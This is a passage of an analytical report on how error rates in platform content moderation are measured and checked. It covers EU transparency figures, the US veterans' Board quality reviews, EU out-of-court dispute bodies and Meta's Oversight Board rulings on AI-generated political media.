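Agarwal and colleagues first tried comparing reversals with an audit instead of a promise, then proved that this does not work. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 4 percent of the posts in some set and reverses the removal of 2 percent. Auditors sample its decisions and correctly conclude that at most 5 percent were wrongly removed. The next year, 8 percent are wrongly removed and 4 percent are reversed, and the auditors correctly raise their maximum to 9 percent. Reversals stay below the maximum in both years. They could exceed it only if the audit or the appeal records were faulty, so the comparison checks the measurements and not the moderation. A 3 percent target fixed beforehand would have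 exposed the second year's failure, because reversals reached 4 percent.

### The figures platforms publish now

Since July 2025 a standard EU template has asked platforms for the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated tools. Accuracy is the share of all a tool's decisions that were right, including decisions to leave a post alone. Precision is the share of its removals that were right, so whatever is left over is the share of wrongful removals. Recall is the share of violations that it caught. Trujillo and colleagues collected the first set of these figures, for the second half of 2025:

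| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Wrongful share of automated removals | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 4% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 3% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 2% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 6% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 2.4% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user posts) | 98.9% | 86% | 14% | 0.15% |

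These are the closest figures to official error rates, and the platforms calculated all of them themselves. The accuracy column is almost useless. YouTube's tool scored 98.9 percent even though it caught only about one violation in 670. If YouTube's three figures describe the same posts, about 1.1 percent broke a rule, and a tool that never removed anything would have scored practically the same. Facebook's tool missed nearly half of all violations, yet its accuracy rounds to 100 percent.

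Precision and recall are more informative, but the figures combine all rules. A platform could judge nudity very accurately and political parody very badly, with little effect on its overall precision. The template includes a breakdown by language, which would at least help in national elections, but only Facebook and Instagram supplied one for all 24 official EU languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

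EU law also leaves "accuracy" undefined. A platform has to describe its method, but it may either re-review a random sample or count the decisions that nobody overturned on appeal. With the second method, a platform can improve its score by rejecting more appeals, and reversals can't be used to check the score because it is calculated from them. Earlier reports were hard to compare for a similar reason. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) found that Instagram reported an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4 percent and TikTok an "error rate" of 1.4 percent. The two terms had no common definition, so we can't conclude that Instagram's software was wrong six times as often.

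Separate error figures for AI-generated content are even harder to find. In TikTok's enforcement report for the last quarter of 2025, 1.8 percent of removed videos were taken down under the rule on edited media and AI-generated content, and 1.6 percent for misinformation, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. If those shares hold worldwide, TikTok could have wrongly removed and then restored every video in the AI category without pushing its overall restored share above 5 percent, so the company's accuracy claim is no evidence of how accurately it applies that rule.

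TikTok also gives figures for single countries. According to Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA*, it removed 1,009,902 videos in Lebanon that quarter and restored 23,953 after successful appeals, which is 2.4 percent of the number removed. If its error budget were 2 percent, TikTok would have missed its target unless at least 15.7 percent of the restorations were not admissions of error. If the budget were 3 percent, the figures would not show whether TikTok had met it. TikTok publishes no budget with these figures, so there is no target to test, and some of the restored videos may have been removed in the previous quarter.

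TikTok also reports that, of the videos it removed for breaking its integrity and authenticity rules, it removed more than 98 percent before anyone reported them. This isn't an error rate, because it leaves out violations that nobody found, and a wrongful removal would count as a success.

### Checking decisions that nobody appealed

Only a random sample covers the decisions that users never contested. Reviewers judge each sampled item without knowing what the platform decided, and the share of items on which they disagree with the platform is an estimate of the error rate. This is practical for wrongful removals because the sample can be fairly small. If about 3 percent of removals are wrongful, a sample of roughly 1,100 removals gives the rate to within one percentage point.

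Missed violations are much harder to measure because they are rare among posts left up. If one such post in a thousand breaks the rule, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten violations. To address this, auditors can sample more heavily from posts that a detector scored as suspicious or that many people saw, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. For political deepfakes, though, reviewers have to trace sources, as the specialists who labelled *Deepfake-Eval-2024* did, which makes each item expensive to review.

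Good sampling doesn't make an error rate reliable if the body itself decides what counts as an error. The best evidence comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on disputed benefits claims and, like a platform, decides far more cases than anyone can check. For almost 15 years, full-time staff lawyers at the Board reviewed a random sample of between 5 and 10 percent of its judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision went out.

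Because drafts were chosen for review at random, *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) could estimate the effect of review by comparing reviewed drafts with unreviewed ones. Across nearly 600,000 cases, the review had no appreciable effect. Veterans appealed reviewed decisions about as often as unreviewed ones, and their appeals succeeded about as often.

Meanwhile the Board was telling Congress that 91 to 95 percent of its decisions were accurate. According to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, published by SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho works, the court above the Board sent back nearly three quarters of the appealed decisions that reviewers had passed as free of error. That figure covers only decisions that people chose to appeal, so it cannot show that the Board was wrong three quarters of the time, or even that its accuracy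 figure was false. The court also often sends a case back because the Board explained its findings badly, even though the outcome may have been right.

The Board's method of counting errors is more damaging. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, described it in *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). Reviewers looked only for errors that the Board considered "undebatable". A majority of the review team and its chief had to agree on an error before anyone told the judge, who could then leave it in. GAO could not verify the Board's accuracy rates for two of the four years it examined because the Board had lost the data.

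Ho and colleagues conclude that the programme was probably ineffective by design. The accuracy rate was a performance measure that affected the Board's funding, so a strict count of errors would have hurt the Board. David Ames, who co-wrote the study and used to run the review office, called the rate "an essentially arbitrary number". The arithmetic of the sampling, which in recent years has covered about 300 cases a month, was mostly sound.

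A platform that adopted the Board's standard for political satire would find almost no mistakes, because nearly every decision about satire is debatable. So someone outside the platform has to define what counts as an error, and preferably choose the reviewers too.

A cheaper check is to compare reviewers' decisions on the same posts. If two people give different yes-or-no answers on 8 percent of posts, one of them is wrong about each of those posts, so their error rates must average at least 4 percent. Like the count of reversals, this is only a minimum, since reviewers who share a training manual can share its mistakes. Disagreement can also mean that the rule is unclear. Many bodies never make this comparison. GAO found that the veterans' Board did not assess whether its judges decided similar cases alike, and the Board disagreed with GAO's recommendation to study the question.

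Outsiders can also plant test cases. Reset.Tech's *Evaluation of Instagram's Processes for Risks to Minors* describes a September 2023 experiment that tested whether the platform removed harmful content after users reported it. Testers who choose the items know the right answers in advance, and planting test cases is one of the few ways to measure missed violations without the company's data. But the method works only for clear-cut items, and a small test proves little. A body that judges 100 out of 100 items correctly could still be wrong on up to about 3 percent of similar cases.

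Testing election rules by posting a convincing deepfake of a real candidate during a campaign would be irresponsible and, in some countries, illegal. It is safer to put test items in the moderators' queue without publishing them, but this requires the platform to cooperate and not warn its moderators.

The EU's main outside check is the yearly independent audit that Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires of the largest platforms, at their own expense. Auditors, including large consultancies such as KPMG and EY, give an opinion on whether the platform meets each of its duties. KPMG (2026), which sells these audits, compared two years of them and found that positive opinions rose from 72 to 79 percent while negative ones fell from 11 to 6 percent. An opinion might cover whether a complaint system works as the law requires, but it does not give the share of complaints that the platform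 decided wrongly.

EY's 2024 audit of Instagram, as Sekwenz and colleagues describe it, judged Meta's moderation systems largely adequate. It also found that Meta did not log decisions in step with making them, and had no fully standardized way to reconcile its transparency reports with its statements of reasons. The auditors did not do a full reconciliation. Instagram's compliance documents include a warning that its indicators for excessive enforcement against political content "rely on experimental classifiers that are not uniformly calibrated", so the documents don't provide a dependable measure of whether Instagram removes too much political speech.

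### Records that do not match

Every method that uses published counts assumes the counts are right. EU platforms report their moderation in periodic transparency reports and in a public database that should receive each statement of reasons, so outsiders can compare the two. Sekwenz and colleagues did this for Instagram. For April to September 2024, Instagram's transparency report listed 18.0 million account terminations and the database listed 12.6 million. The next report listed 18.5 million, and the database 23.7 million.

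The reports' own figures did not add up either. In the first report, the removals listed by rule came to 71 million fewer than the total of 76 million, and the rest were placed in an undefined category of "other violations". By the fourth report, the gap had shrunk to about 148,000. Total removals fell from 76 million to under 7 million over the same four reports, and Instagram did not explain why. Sekwenz and colleagues could not trace Instagram's measures against election interference in either source.

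The standard template was supposed to fix much of this. Platforms published their first reports under it in early 2026, as the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) announced. Trujillo and colleagues compared the reports of all eight platforms with the database and found substantial inconsistencies in every case. The two sources nearly agreed for Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest on actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules. TikTok listed 259 million such actions in its report and 169 million in the database. YouTube listed 30 million for user posts in its report and 170,000 in the database. X listed 21 million in its report and none in the database.

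Gaps like these can change the result of the reversal test. If TikTok had reversed 6 million of those actions, its reversal rate would have been 3.5 percent using the database's total and 2.3 percent using the report's. With a 3 percent budget, it would have failed using the database's total and passed using the report's. The gaps don't show which total is right, and they aren't evidence of wrong decisions about posts. Platforms may count differently or run the two reporting systems separately.

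Synthetic content is especially hard to find in the database. Platforms can select "synthetic media" as a content type, but TikTok never did so in 169 million entries, while X did so in almost all of its 218,000, which is hardly believable. The explanations attached to removals do not help much. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026) reproduces TikTok's explanation for removing an item as "Misinformation", from an entry the database received on 18 May 2026. The explanation covers both hoaxes and misleading AI-generated content, so a reader cannot tell which TikTok thought it had found.

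Entries also arrive late. In the second half of 2025, the median delay between a decision and its appearance in the database was 31 days for X and 18 days for TikTok. With delays that long, researchers would typically learn of a removal made in the last two weeks of a campaign only after the vote.

### What a body would have to publish

Agarwal and colleagues list what outsiders need before they can check a platform's claims. Adapted to political content and with random samples added, the list comes to this:

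- The exact set of decisions that the figures cover, by rule, language, country and period, with AI-made content separate from other misinformation.
- The number of decisions in that set, the number that users could appeal, the number the platform reversed and the number of confirmed misses. Each reversal must belong to the set.
- An error budget with the date on which the platform fixed it, and a statement that it did not derive the budget from appeal results.
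- The source of every accuracy figure, whether a random sample, the appeal record or the company's own impression.
- For each random sample, how the platform drew it, who reviewed it, what they counted as an error and whether they knew the original decision.
- The break-even value of e wherever the reversals exceed the budget.

Platforms already hold most of these numbers, and the EU template comes close to requiring the first two items and the fourth. Current rules do not require the error budget. A platform has to disclose how accurate its tools were, but it never has to say in advance how accurate they should be, so it has no stated target to be held to. Election authorities are further behind because they publish no appeal data that could supply the second item.

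If a budget were compulsory, platforms would be tempted to choose a figure they could never miss, or to redraw the set of decisions until the results looked better. Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring platforms to publish the same target they use internally, to fix the set of decisions along with the target, and to give a reason for any change. That would help, but only a regulator with access to internal documents could confirm that the two targets match. Ho and Marcus, in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, ask government agencies more generally to disclose enough for judges, policymakers and the public to verify that quality reviews work.

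Error rates would still be hard to estimate in small elections. If a platform removed 200 posts under its deepfake rule during a regional campaign, a random sample of them would be too small for a precise estimate, though reviewers could re-examine all 200. The reversal test would still work because it only counts reversals. A 3 percent budget allows six wrongful removals out of 200, so seven reversals would exceed it. But if the platform had granted even one of those seven appeals by mistake, the number of wrongful removals would fall to six, which is within the budget.

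## Do Europe's independent dispute bodies correct the platforms, and who checks them?

A platform's appeal records cannot reveal mistakes that its moderators and appeal team share, but an outside reviewer can find them. Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets EU users take disputes with platforms to certified dispute settlement bodies. Two of these, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin and User Rights in Berlin, have published detailed figures. Both rule against platforms more often than not. But most of the Centre's rulings involved no review of the disputed content, and Meta in particular seldom acts on rulings against it.

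### How a dispute proceeds

An organisation based in the EU can ask the Digital Services Coordinator of its home country for a certificate, which lasts up to five years and can be renewed. Among other conditions, the organisation must be financially independent of platforms and users, and it cannot tie its members' pay to the outcome of disputes. The certificate is valid across the EU but can be limited to certain content, platforms or languages, as the European Commission explains.

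A user whose post or account a platform has restricted can choose any certified body that covers the dispute, and so can someone who reported a post that the platform left up. A candidate could contest the removal of a genuine campaign video or a refusal to remove a deepfake. According to *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, from the Czech regulator CTU, users need not try the platform's own complaint system first. Thomas Hughes, chief executive of Appeals Centre Europe, said in an interview for Jahangir's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* (2025) that the Centre's users should have done so.

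Article 21, reproduced in Prighter's *Out-of-court dispute settlement*, requires only that both sides engage in good faith and does not list what a platform must hand over. A platform may refuse to take part if a dispute about the same content on the same grounds has already been resolved. The dispute bodies have had to work out for themselves what to request. Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the disputed post or, if the platform suspended an account, for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. If nothing arrives within 30 days, the Centre can issue a default decision, ruling for the user without reviewing the merits. When a user wants a post taken down, the Centre can instead view it through the user's link.

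A platform that loses pays the user's reasonable expenses as well as the dispute body's fees. If the platform wins, the user owes it nothing unless the user clearly acted in bad faith. The body can charge platforms no more than its costs, and users pay either nothing or a nominal fee. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to decide a case, which is within the 90-day limit for ordinary cases but longer than many election campaigns.

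The dispute bodies' decisions are non-binding because experts and policymakers feared, during the negotiations over the Act, that binding decisions would in effect privatise the courts (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026, *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*).

### The same cases, three different rates

Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. By the end of that period it had made 10,285 decisions, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 7,378 of them the platform had not supplied the content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. It reviewed the content in the other 2,907 cases, reversing the platform in 1,714 and upholding it in 1,193.

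| How the rate is calculated | Cases | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversals after review, out of reviewed cases | 1,714 of 2,907 | 59% |
| Reversals after review, out of all decisions | 1,714 of 10,285 | 17% |
| Reversals after review plus defaults, out of all decisions | 9,092 of 10,285 | 88% |

Only the 59 percent figure measures how often the Centre disagreed with a platform after seeing what the dispute was about. The 88 percent figure counts every missing file as a platform mistake, and the 17 percent figure counts every missing file as a correct decision. Without more information about these default cases, the share of these platform decisions that the Centre would have rejected on the merits could be anywhere from 17 to 88 percent.

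Most of the defaults concerned suspended accounts. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but got the content it needed in fewer than 150, and reversed the platform's decision in 35 percent of those. It reversed 52 percent of the nearly 600 removals it reviewed and 63 percent of the more than 2,100 decisions to leave a post up. If the default cases had been reversed at the same rates as reviewed cases of the same type, the overall reversal rate would have been about 47 percent. This is a rough guess, because the Centre reviewed few suspensions and platforms may be more willing to share cases they expect to win. Since users choose what to dispute, none of these rates applies to platforms' decisions in general.

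What the headline figure counts has also changed. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), which covers November 2024 to August 2025, reported that the Centre had overturned the platform's decision in more than three quarters of over 1,500 cases. That figure included defaults, but the 59 percent published the next year did not, so the apparent fall does not show that platforms improved.

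The latest figure, 74 percent, also leaves out the defaults. It covers nearly 5,000 reviewed decisions from October 2025 to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). A surge in disputes about scams that platforms had left online explains part of the rise. The Centre found violations in 86 percent of more than 1,000 such cases, but the rate would still be about 71 percent without them. Six months of this period overlap with the earlier report, so the change in the most recent cases must have been sharper than the difference between the two headline figures.

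### Why platforms do not hand over the content

Hughes told Jahangir that defaults mostly happen because the platform cannot find the post or refuses to share it. The platform may fail to find a post even though the user has given the details that it and the Centre agreed on in advance. It may refuse to share one because, for example, it thinks the dispute falls outside Article 21.

Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms have sometimes sent only the text of the user's profile. Some have also argued that Article 21 does not cover bans for repeated violations, an argument Appeals Centre Europe rejects. This disagreement matters in politics because a mid-campaign suspension stops a candidate from posting on the platform at all, whereas a removal affects one post.

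Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that YouTube sent the Centre no content during the period covered by the Centre's first report, and that the Centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. A YouTube spokesperson said the Centre lacked the safeguards needed for sharing users' data. Hughes called this misleading. The Centre had spent a year talking to YouTube, but had signed data-sharing agreements with Meta, Pinterest and TikTok in far less time. Paddy Leerssen, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, said in the same article that large platforms had used data protection law as a shield before.

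YouTube and the Centre have since signed an agreement. According to the 2026 report, the Centre reviewed 227 of YouTube's decisions to leave posts up and reversed 121 of them. The privacy problem was therefore solvable, although the agreement does not show which side conceded. YouTube still says that comments fall outside the Act.

Some of the failures are administrative or technical. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that a complicated sign-up process with platforms hindered cooperation in about 44 percent of the admissible cases at RTR, the Austrian body. The dedicated connection between Hungary's body and the platform that dominates its caseload had technical faults throughout 2025.

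Platforms also influence how many disputes arise. They must tell users that the bodies exist, and Hughes thinks how clearly they do this is the biggest reason some platforms face many more disputes than others. The Centre received nearly 5,200 eligible disputes about Facebook and fewer than 500 about YouTube. A low count may only mean that a platform has made the bodies hard to find.

### How few of the cases concern political fakes

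Neither the Centre nor User Rights reports synthetic political content as a category. The closest category is misinformation, which made up 11 percent of the cases the Centre reviewed. In 12 of these cases the platform had removed a post, and the Centre upheld every removal. In the other 310 the platform had left a post up, and the Centre reversed 96 of those decisions and upheld 214.

Twelve cases are too few to establish that platforms remove misinformation accurately. Even in a random sample, platforms could be right in all 12 cases and still be wrong about one removal in five overall. The 310 cases are enough to calculate a rate of 31 percent, half the rate for all posts left up. But that rate combines AI-made fakes with other falsehoods, and elections with other subjects.

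The Centre judges whether a platform applied its own rules, with some regard to human rights, so a user who correctly reports a political post as false may still lose if those rules allow the post. The low rate therefore does not mean that the other 69 percent of posts were true.

One of the reversals shows that a successful complaint may not get a video taken down. In March 2026 International Media Support, a non-profit that supports journalism, disputed a TikTok video in which a newsreader seemed to talk about Russia launching missiles at Ukraine. Somebody had added an artificial voiceover and used AI to match the presenter's lips to it. The Centre ruled that the video broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content and told TikTok, but the video was still online in mid-April.

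Many deepfakes would never reach the Centre. Its certificate covers platforms' terms and conditions, not illegal content, so it cannot decide whether a video breaks a national election law. It also does not accept disputes about impersonation, an obvious ground for reporting a deepfake of a politician. Neither the Centre nor User Rights covered X, according to the Centre's report and the Commission's list. But the list did include Platform Control, a smaller German body whose remit extends to all the largest platforms from May 2026.

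### Whether platforms carry out the rulings

User Rights has measured what happens after its decisions more carefully than the Centre has. Its 2025 figures appear in an overview by Eder and colleagues, published by the DSA Observatory, a research project that follows the Act. Two of the five authors work for User Rights, and the other three work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and compliance advice. Both organisations stand to gain if dispute settlement grows, so the overview's favourable reading of the figures is not independent, even though some of the figures it reports are unflattering to the system.

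User Rights received 8,749 cases and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible, about half of those because they fell outside Article 21. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of the proceedings it concluded, but in only 72.1 percent of the cases in which it carried out a substantive legal review. Missing content explains much of the difference. In disputes over restricted posts where User Rights expected the platform to supply the content, it decided 66 percent on the basis of missing information, nearly always in the user's favour.

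The overview also gives two measures of whether the ruling made any difference:

| Measure | TikTok | LinkedIn | Meta's platforms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The content was handled as User Rights recommended | Near 90% | Not given | About 13% |
| The user got what they asked for | 69% | 53% | Below 7% |

The first measure, 64.9 percent across all platforms, overstates how often platforms carry out rulings against them, because it also counts cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and cases in which the platform gave way before any ruling. TikTok therefore carried out at most about 90 percent of the rulings it lost, and probably less, while Meta carried out at most about 13 percent. The second measure is closer to what a candidate with a missing video would want to know, but it also counts cases that users deserved to lose against the platform.

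Some disputes end before a ruling. User Rights passes the user's explanation to the platform, which can reverse its decision immediately. Platforms did so in 35.8 percent of completed cases, but the rate was over half at one platform and around 2 percent at another. At the Central European Appeals Hub, a Slovak body, platforms reversed their decisions before a ruling in 16 of 165 concluded cases. These early reversals may be the bodies' most useful effect, since the user gets a remedy without waiting for an opinion that the platform can ignore. As with reversals on internal appeal, not all of them are admissions of error.

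The Centre has much weaker evidence on compliance, because platforms do not consistently tell it what they did. It knows that they complied in some cases. For example, Meta restored a Czech photographer's picture in March 2026, about three months after the photographer disputed its removal. But the Centre also sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on posts disputed by three civil society groups, mostly about hate speech, and knows of only a handful that were carried out. Platforms rejected the rest or did not reply.

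This seems at odds with TikTok's good record at User Rights, since TikTok was one of the four platforms involved. Perhaps companies find it easier to restore a post for its owner than to remove one at a stranger's request. If so, the bodies would be better at correcting wrongful removals than missed violations, and a voter who reports a deepfake would have the weaker remedy. The published figures do not separate the two kinds of case by platform, so this remains a guess.

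The Centre's chief executive argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) that non-binding rulings still matter because together they expose recurring failures. The Act lists carrying out the bodies' decisions as one way the largest platforms can reduce the risks they create, so a regulator could use a poor compliance record as evidence in a wider case against a company. That might change how a platform treats later posts, but it would not help a user whose ruling the platform had ignored.

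The Commission has stronger powers than the dispute bodies. On 30 November 2026 it made commitments by Meta legally binding, giving the company four months to simplify reporting and internal complaints on Facebook and Instagram. Reporting illegal content will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). But *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) points out that the changes do not solve the problem of unjustified account suspensions, which is also where the dispute bodies have achieved least.

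### Money and the pull towards complainants

The bodies' most obvious incentive comes from their fees. According to Sullivan and colleagues, all eleven bodies that held certificates in September 2026 were free to users, and the platform paid whether it won or lost. Users choose the body, so one that charges them loses cases to one that doesn't. Appeals Centre Europe announced a five-euro fee but never charged it, and Italy's ADR Center dropped a ten-euro fee. Hungary's regulator abolished a similar fee in March 2026, officially to remove a barrier to access.

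Sullivan and colleagues argue that this rewards quantity over quality. Their organization, the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, runs a working group of platforms on the subject, and platforms would like to pay for fewer disputes. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, likewise complained in its *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) that platforms usually pay regardless of the outcome.

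The best evidence for the dispute bodies comes from an experiment that helped inspire Article 21. In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec had people play a game that imitated content moderation, with and without an outside dispute process. Access to the process made the platforms' decisions more accurate. But complainants in the game paid a significant fee, which they got back only if they won, and the rulings bound the platform. The current system has neither feature, so the experiment is no evidence that the system will have the same effect.

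Charging complainants a fee would deter frivolous complaints, but it would also deter people who posted a parody and have little to gain from a dispute. The absence of such a fee does not prove that the bodies are biased, since members' pay cannot depend on the result and platforms would have good reason to ignore a body that always ruled for complainants. The bodies still have a commercial interest in being popular with complainants, because a body with no cases has no income. A default decision is a ruling for the user, so on a plain reading of Article 21 the platform owes the body's fee even though nobody reviewed the case.

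High reversal rates could result from a body favouring complainants, from users bringing mostly strong cases, or from platforms often being wrong. The Centre's results are some evidence against a crude bias towards complainants, since it upheld the platform's decision in about two thirds of the suspensions it reviewed and in more than two thirds of the complaints about misinformation left up.

The Centre's origins raise the opposite suspicion. It started with a grant from the Meta-funded Oversight Board Trust, and Hughes was the founding director of the Oversight Board. More than four fifths of the Centre's eligible disputes concern Facebook or Instagram. To be certified, the Centre had to be financially independent of platforms, and the Irish regulator was satisfied that it was.

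The Centre's figures show no consistent leaning towards Meta. Where platforms had left posts up, the Centre reversed 71 percent of Instagram's decisions, the highest rate, compared with 63 percent of TikTok's and 55 percent of Facebook's. Where platforms had removed posts, Facebook had the highest reversal rate, also 55 percent. The cases differ between platforms, so we can't tell from these rates whether the Centre favours Meta. A sceptic would want to see the terms of the grant and have someone outside the Centre judge a sample of its Meta decisions again.

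### Different bodies, different standards

Users can choose which body hears their dispute, and Ireland's regulator has certified two that could decide the same case differently. Coimisiún na Meán's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies* explains that Appeals Centre Europe applies platforms' terms and conditions, while Impress Dispute Resolutions, certified in May 2026, decides whether certain kinds of content are illegal under Irish law. A deepfake of a minister could be lawful in Ireland and still break TikTok's rules on AI-generated content. Impress could then rule that it may stay up and the Centre that it should come down, each correctly applying its own standard.

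Some differences between the bodies are defensible so long as users understand them, but others are harder to justify. HateAid, a German organisation that supports people who face online abuse, took 50 cases to four bodies between April 2024 and July 2025. It found User Rights quick and transparent, while ADROIT in Malta and RTR in Austria let cases run for months (*Rights without reach*, 2025). The test was small, but nobody has published a larger comparison of these bodies from the user's side.

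The bodies also differ in how much they explain their decisions. User Rights publishes anonymised decisions with reasons, which lets outsiders criticise them. The Centre publishes summaries of selected cases and has promised to tell users and platforms more about the reasons for its rulings. Without reasons, a platform's moderators don't learn why a body disagreed with them.

### What regulators can do about a bad body

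A Digital Services Coordinator must withdraw a body's certificate if an investigation finds that the body no longer meets the conditions. It can open the investigation itself or act on information from others, so a platform or an unhappy user could prompt one. The body has a right to respond before the certificate is withdrawn. Certificates also expire. The Centre's runs until September 2029, when it will have to satisfy the regulator again.

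Withdrawing certification would suit a body that took money from a party or had no competent staff, but it is too severe for one that is slow or that misjudges political satire in a third of its cases. It would also leave users with fewer bodies to take their disputes to. Short of withdrawal, the coordinator must report every two years on the bodies it has certified, including their shortcomings, and recommend improvements where needed.

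In November 2026 the European Commission also published an outside study of the system as a whole. MLex's *Online platforms to be focus of EU Commission study on content dispute* (2025) had reported that it was planned as a six-month contract worth 60,000 euros. The resulting *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* concluded that the system works but that its effectiveness depends on clearer law, more consistent procedures and better cooperation. It identified problems with eligibility, fees, the exchange of case information, how platforms tell users about the bodies, and how rulings are carried out.

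The researchers relied on documents, legal analysis and consultations with the bodies, platforms and regulators. These methods can show that a procedure is failing, but they can't measure how often a body decides wrongly.

Regulators could start by having several bodies judge the same set of political posts under the same platform's rules. Any disagreement would give a minimum error rate for the group, as it does between two moderators. The coordinators' power to demand additional information might be enough to start such a test, and the test would cost little compared with the fees that platforms already pay.

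## What does Meta's Oversight Board show about a watchdog paid for by the company it judges?

Europe's dispute settlement bodies can only advise Meta, which rarely takes the advice. The Oversight Board can order the company to remove or restore a post, because Meta agreed to obey such orders when it created the Board. Meta also pays for the Board, and had provided over $280 million by May 2026, according to Tolomia's *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (2026).

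### How the Board works

Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has already paid in. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its first five years, lists this among the protections for its members' independent judgement, along with fixed terms and its own leadership. Under the charter, Meta chose the first co-chairs and then picked the other founding members with them. A committee of the Board now selects new members, and the trustees formally appoint them for three years at a time. Meta therefore has little direct say over who joins, although it appoints the trustees.

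In 2024 the Board received 558,235 appeals, a third more than the year before, and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Meta can also refer cases, but it referred only eight that year. The Board looks for cases that could affect many users, matter to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies. It can only choose from the cases it receives, and 33 percent of appeals came from the United States and Canada, compared with 3 percent from sub-Saharan Africa, so a deceptive video in a Kenyan election is much less likely to reach the Board than one in an American election.

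The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes three kinds of decision, all binding on Meta. A standard decision examines the post in depth. A summary decision covers a case in which Meta changed its mind after the Board selected it. These made up 31 of the 65 decisions in 2024. The Board keeps expedited decisions for urgent situations and issued two that year, both about the crisis after Venezuela's election.

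A Board ruling applies to the post in dispute, and the charter also commits Meta to consider whether it can feasibly apply the ruling to identical posts in a similar context. The Board can seek wider changes only through recommendations, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days (it originally promised 30) but may refuse. Most of the Board's potential influence on political deepfakes therefore depends on whether Meta accepts its recommendations.

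### The rulings on altered political media

In February 2024 the Board ruled on a clip edited without AI to make it look as if US President Joe Biden had touched his adult granddaughter inappropriately. Meta's rule on manipulated media then covered only AI-made video in which people seemed to say things they had not said, so the Board agreed that the clip could stay up. But it told Meta to extend the rule to audio, to things people had not done, and to any method of editing, and to label altered media that broke no other rule instead of removing it.

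Meta accepted these recommendations and began labelling AI content in May 2024. This is the Board's clearest influence on Meta's rules, though Meta might have done the same without it, as TikTok adopted a rule on AI-generated content without a similar board. According to the Oversight Board, users viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram over 29 days that October. These totals don't show how many political deepfakes carried a label.

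Meta probably labeled few of the dangerous posts, because of how its labeling system works. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) describes Meta's three labels. "AI Info" merely tells viewers that somebody used AI. "High Risk" marks digitally altered content that is particularly likely to deceive the public about something important, and "High Risk AI" marks such content when it was made or altered with AI. Meta can apply AI Info automatically only to still images, as the Board revealed in a 2025 case about a recording of an alleged plot to rig elections in Iraqi Kurdistan. For video and audio, Meta relies on uploaders to disclose their use of AI, which somebody who wants to deceive voters will not do. Only Meta's in-house policy staff can apply a High Risk label, and only to posts that someone has escalated to them.

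The Board found in November 2025 that this process had failed for a video that paired protest footage with chants supporting Rodrigo Duterte. The video was posted after the Philippines had sent Duterte, its former president, to the International Criminal Court. According to Dataconomy's *Oversight Board permits manipulated Duterte video on Facebook* (2025), the Board agreed with Meta that the video could stay up but thought it needed a High Risk label. Fact-checkers in the Philippines had already rated similar videos false, so the Board asked Meta to give fact-checkers a separate queue for posts that resemble ones they have already checked.

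The next case concerned an AI-made video of the Israeli city of Haifa in ruins. A Facebook page posing as a news outlet posted it on 15 June 2025, two days into the conflict between Israel and Iran, and it got more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it a total of nine times, but nobody at Meta looked at it. Meta's misinformation software queued it for outside fact-checkers, who never reached it. Meta's policy staff examined the video only after the Board selected the case, and they decided against a label because too much time had passed for one to be useful.

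The Board ruled in March 2026 that the video should have carried a High Risk AI label, but Meta had already removed it. The Board had asked who was behind the page, which led Meta to investigate, disable three accounts for deceptive behaviour and remove the page along with the video. These questions had more effect than the ruling could have had. The Board also searched Meta's platforms itself and found several unlabelled versions of the video still circulating weeks after the original post.

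Even a High Risk label does not make Meta's systems show a post to fewer people. At most, users who try to share the post see a pop-up warning. Some Board members argued that in a war Meta should also reduce the reach of posts with this label, but the Board as a whole did not recommend this.

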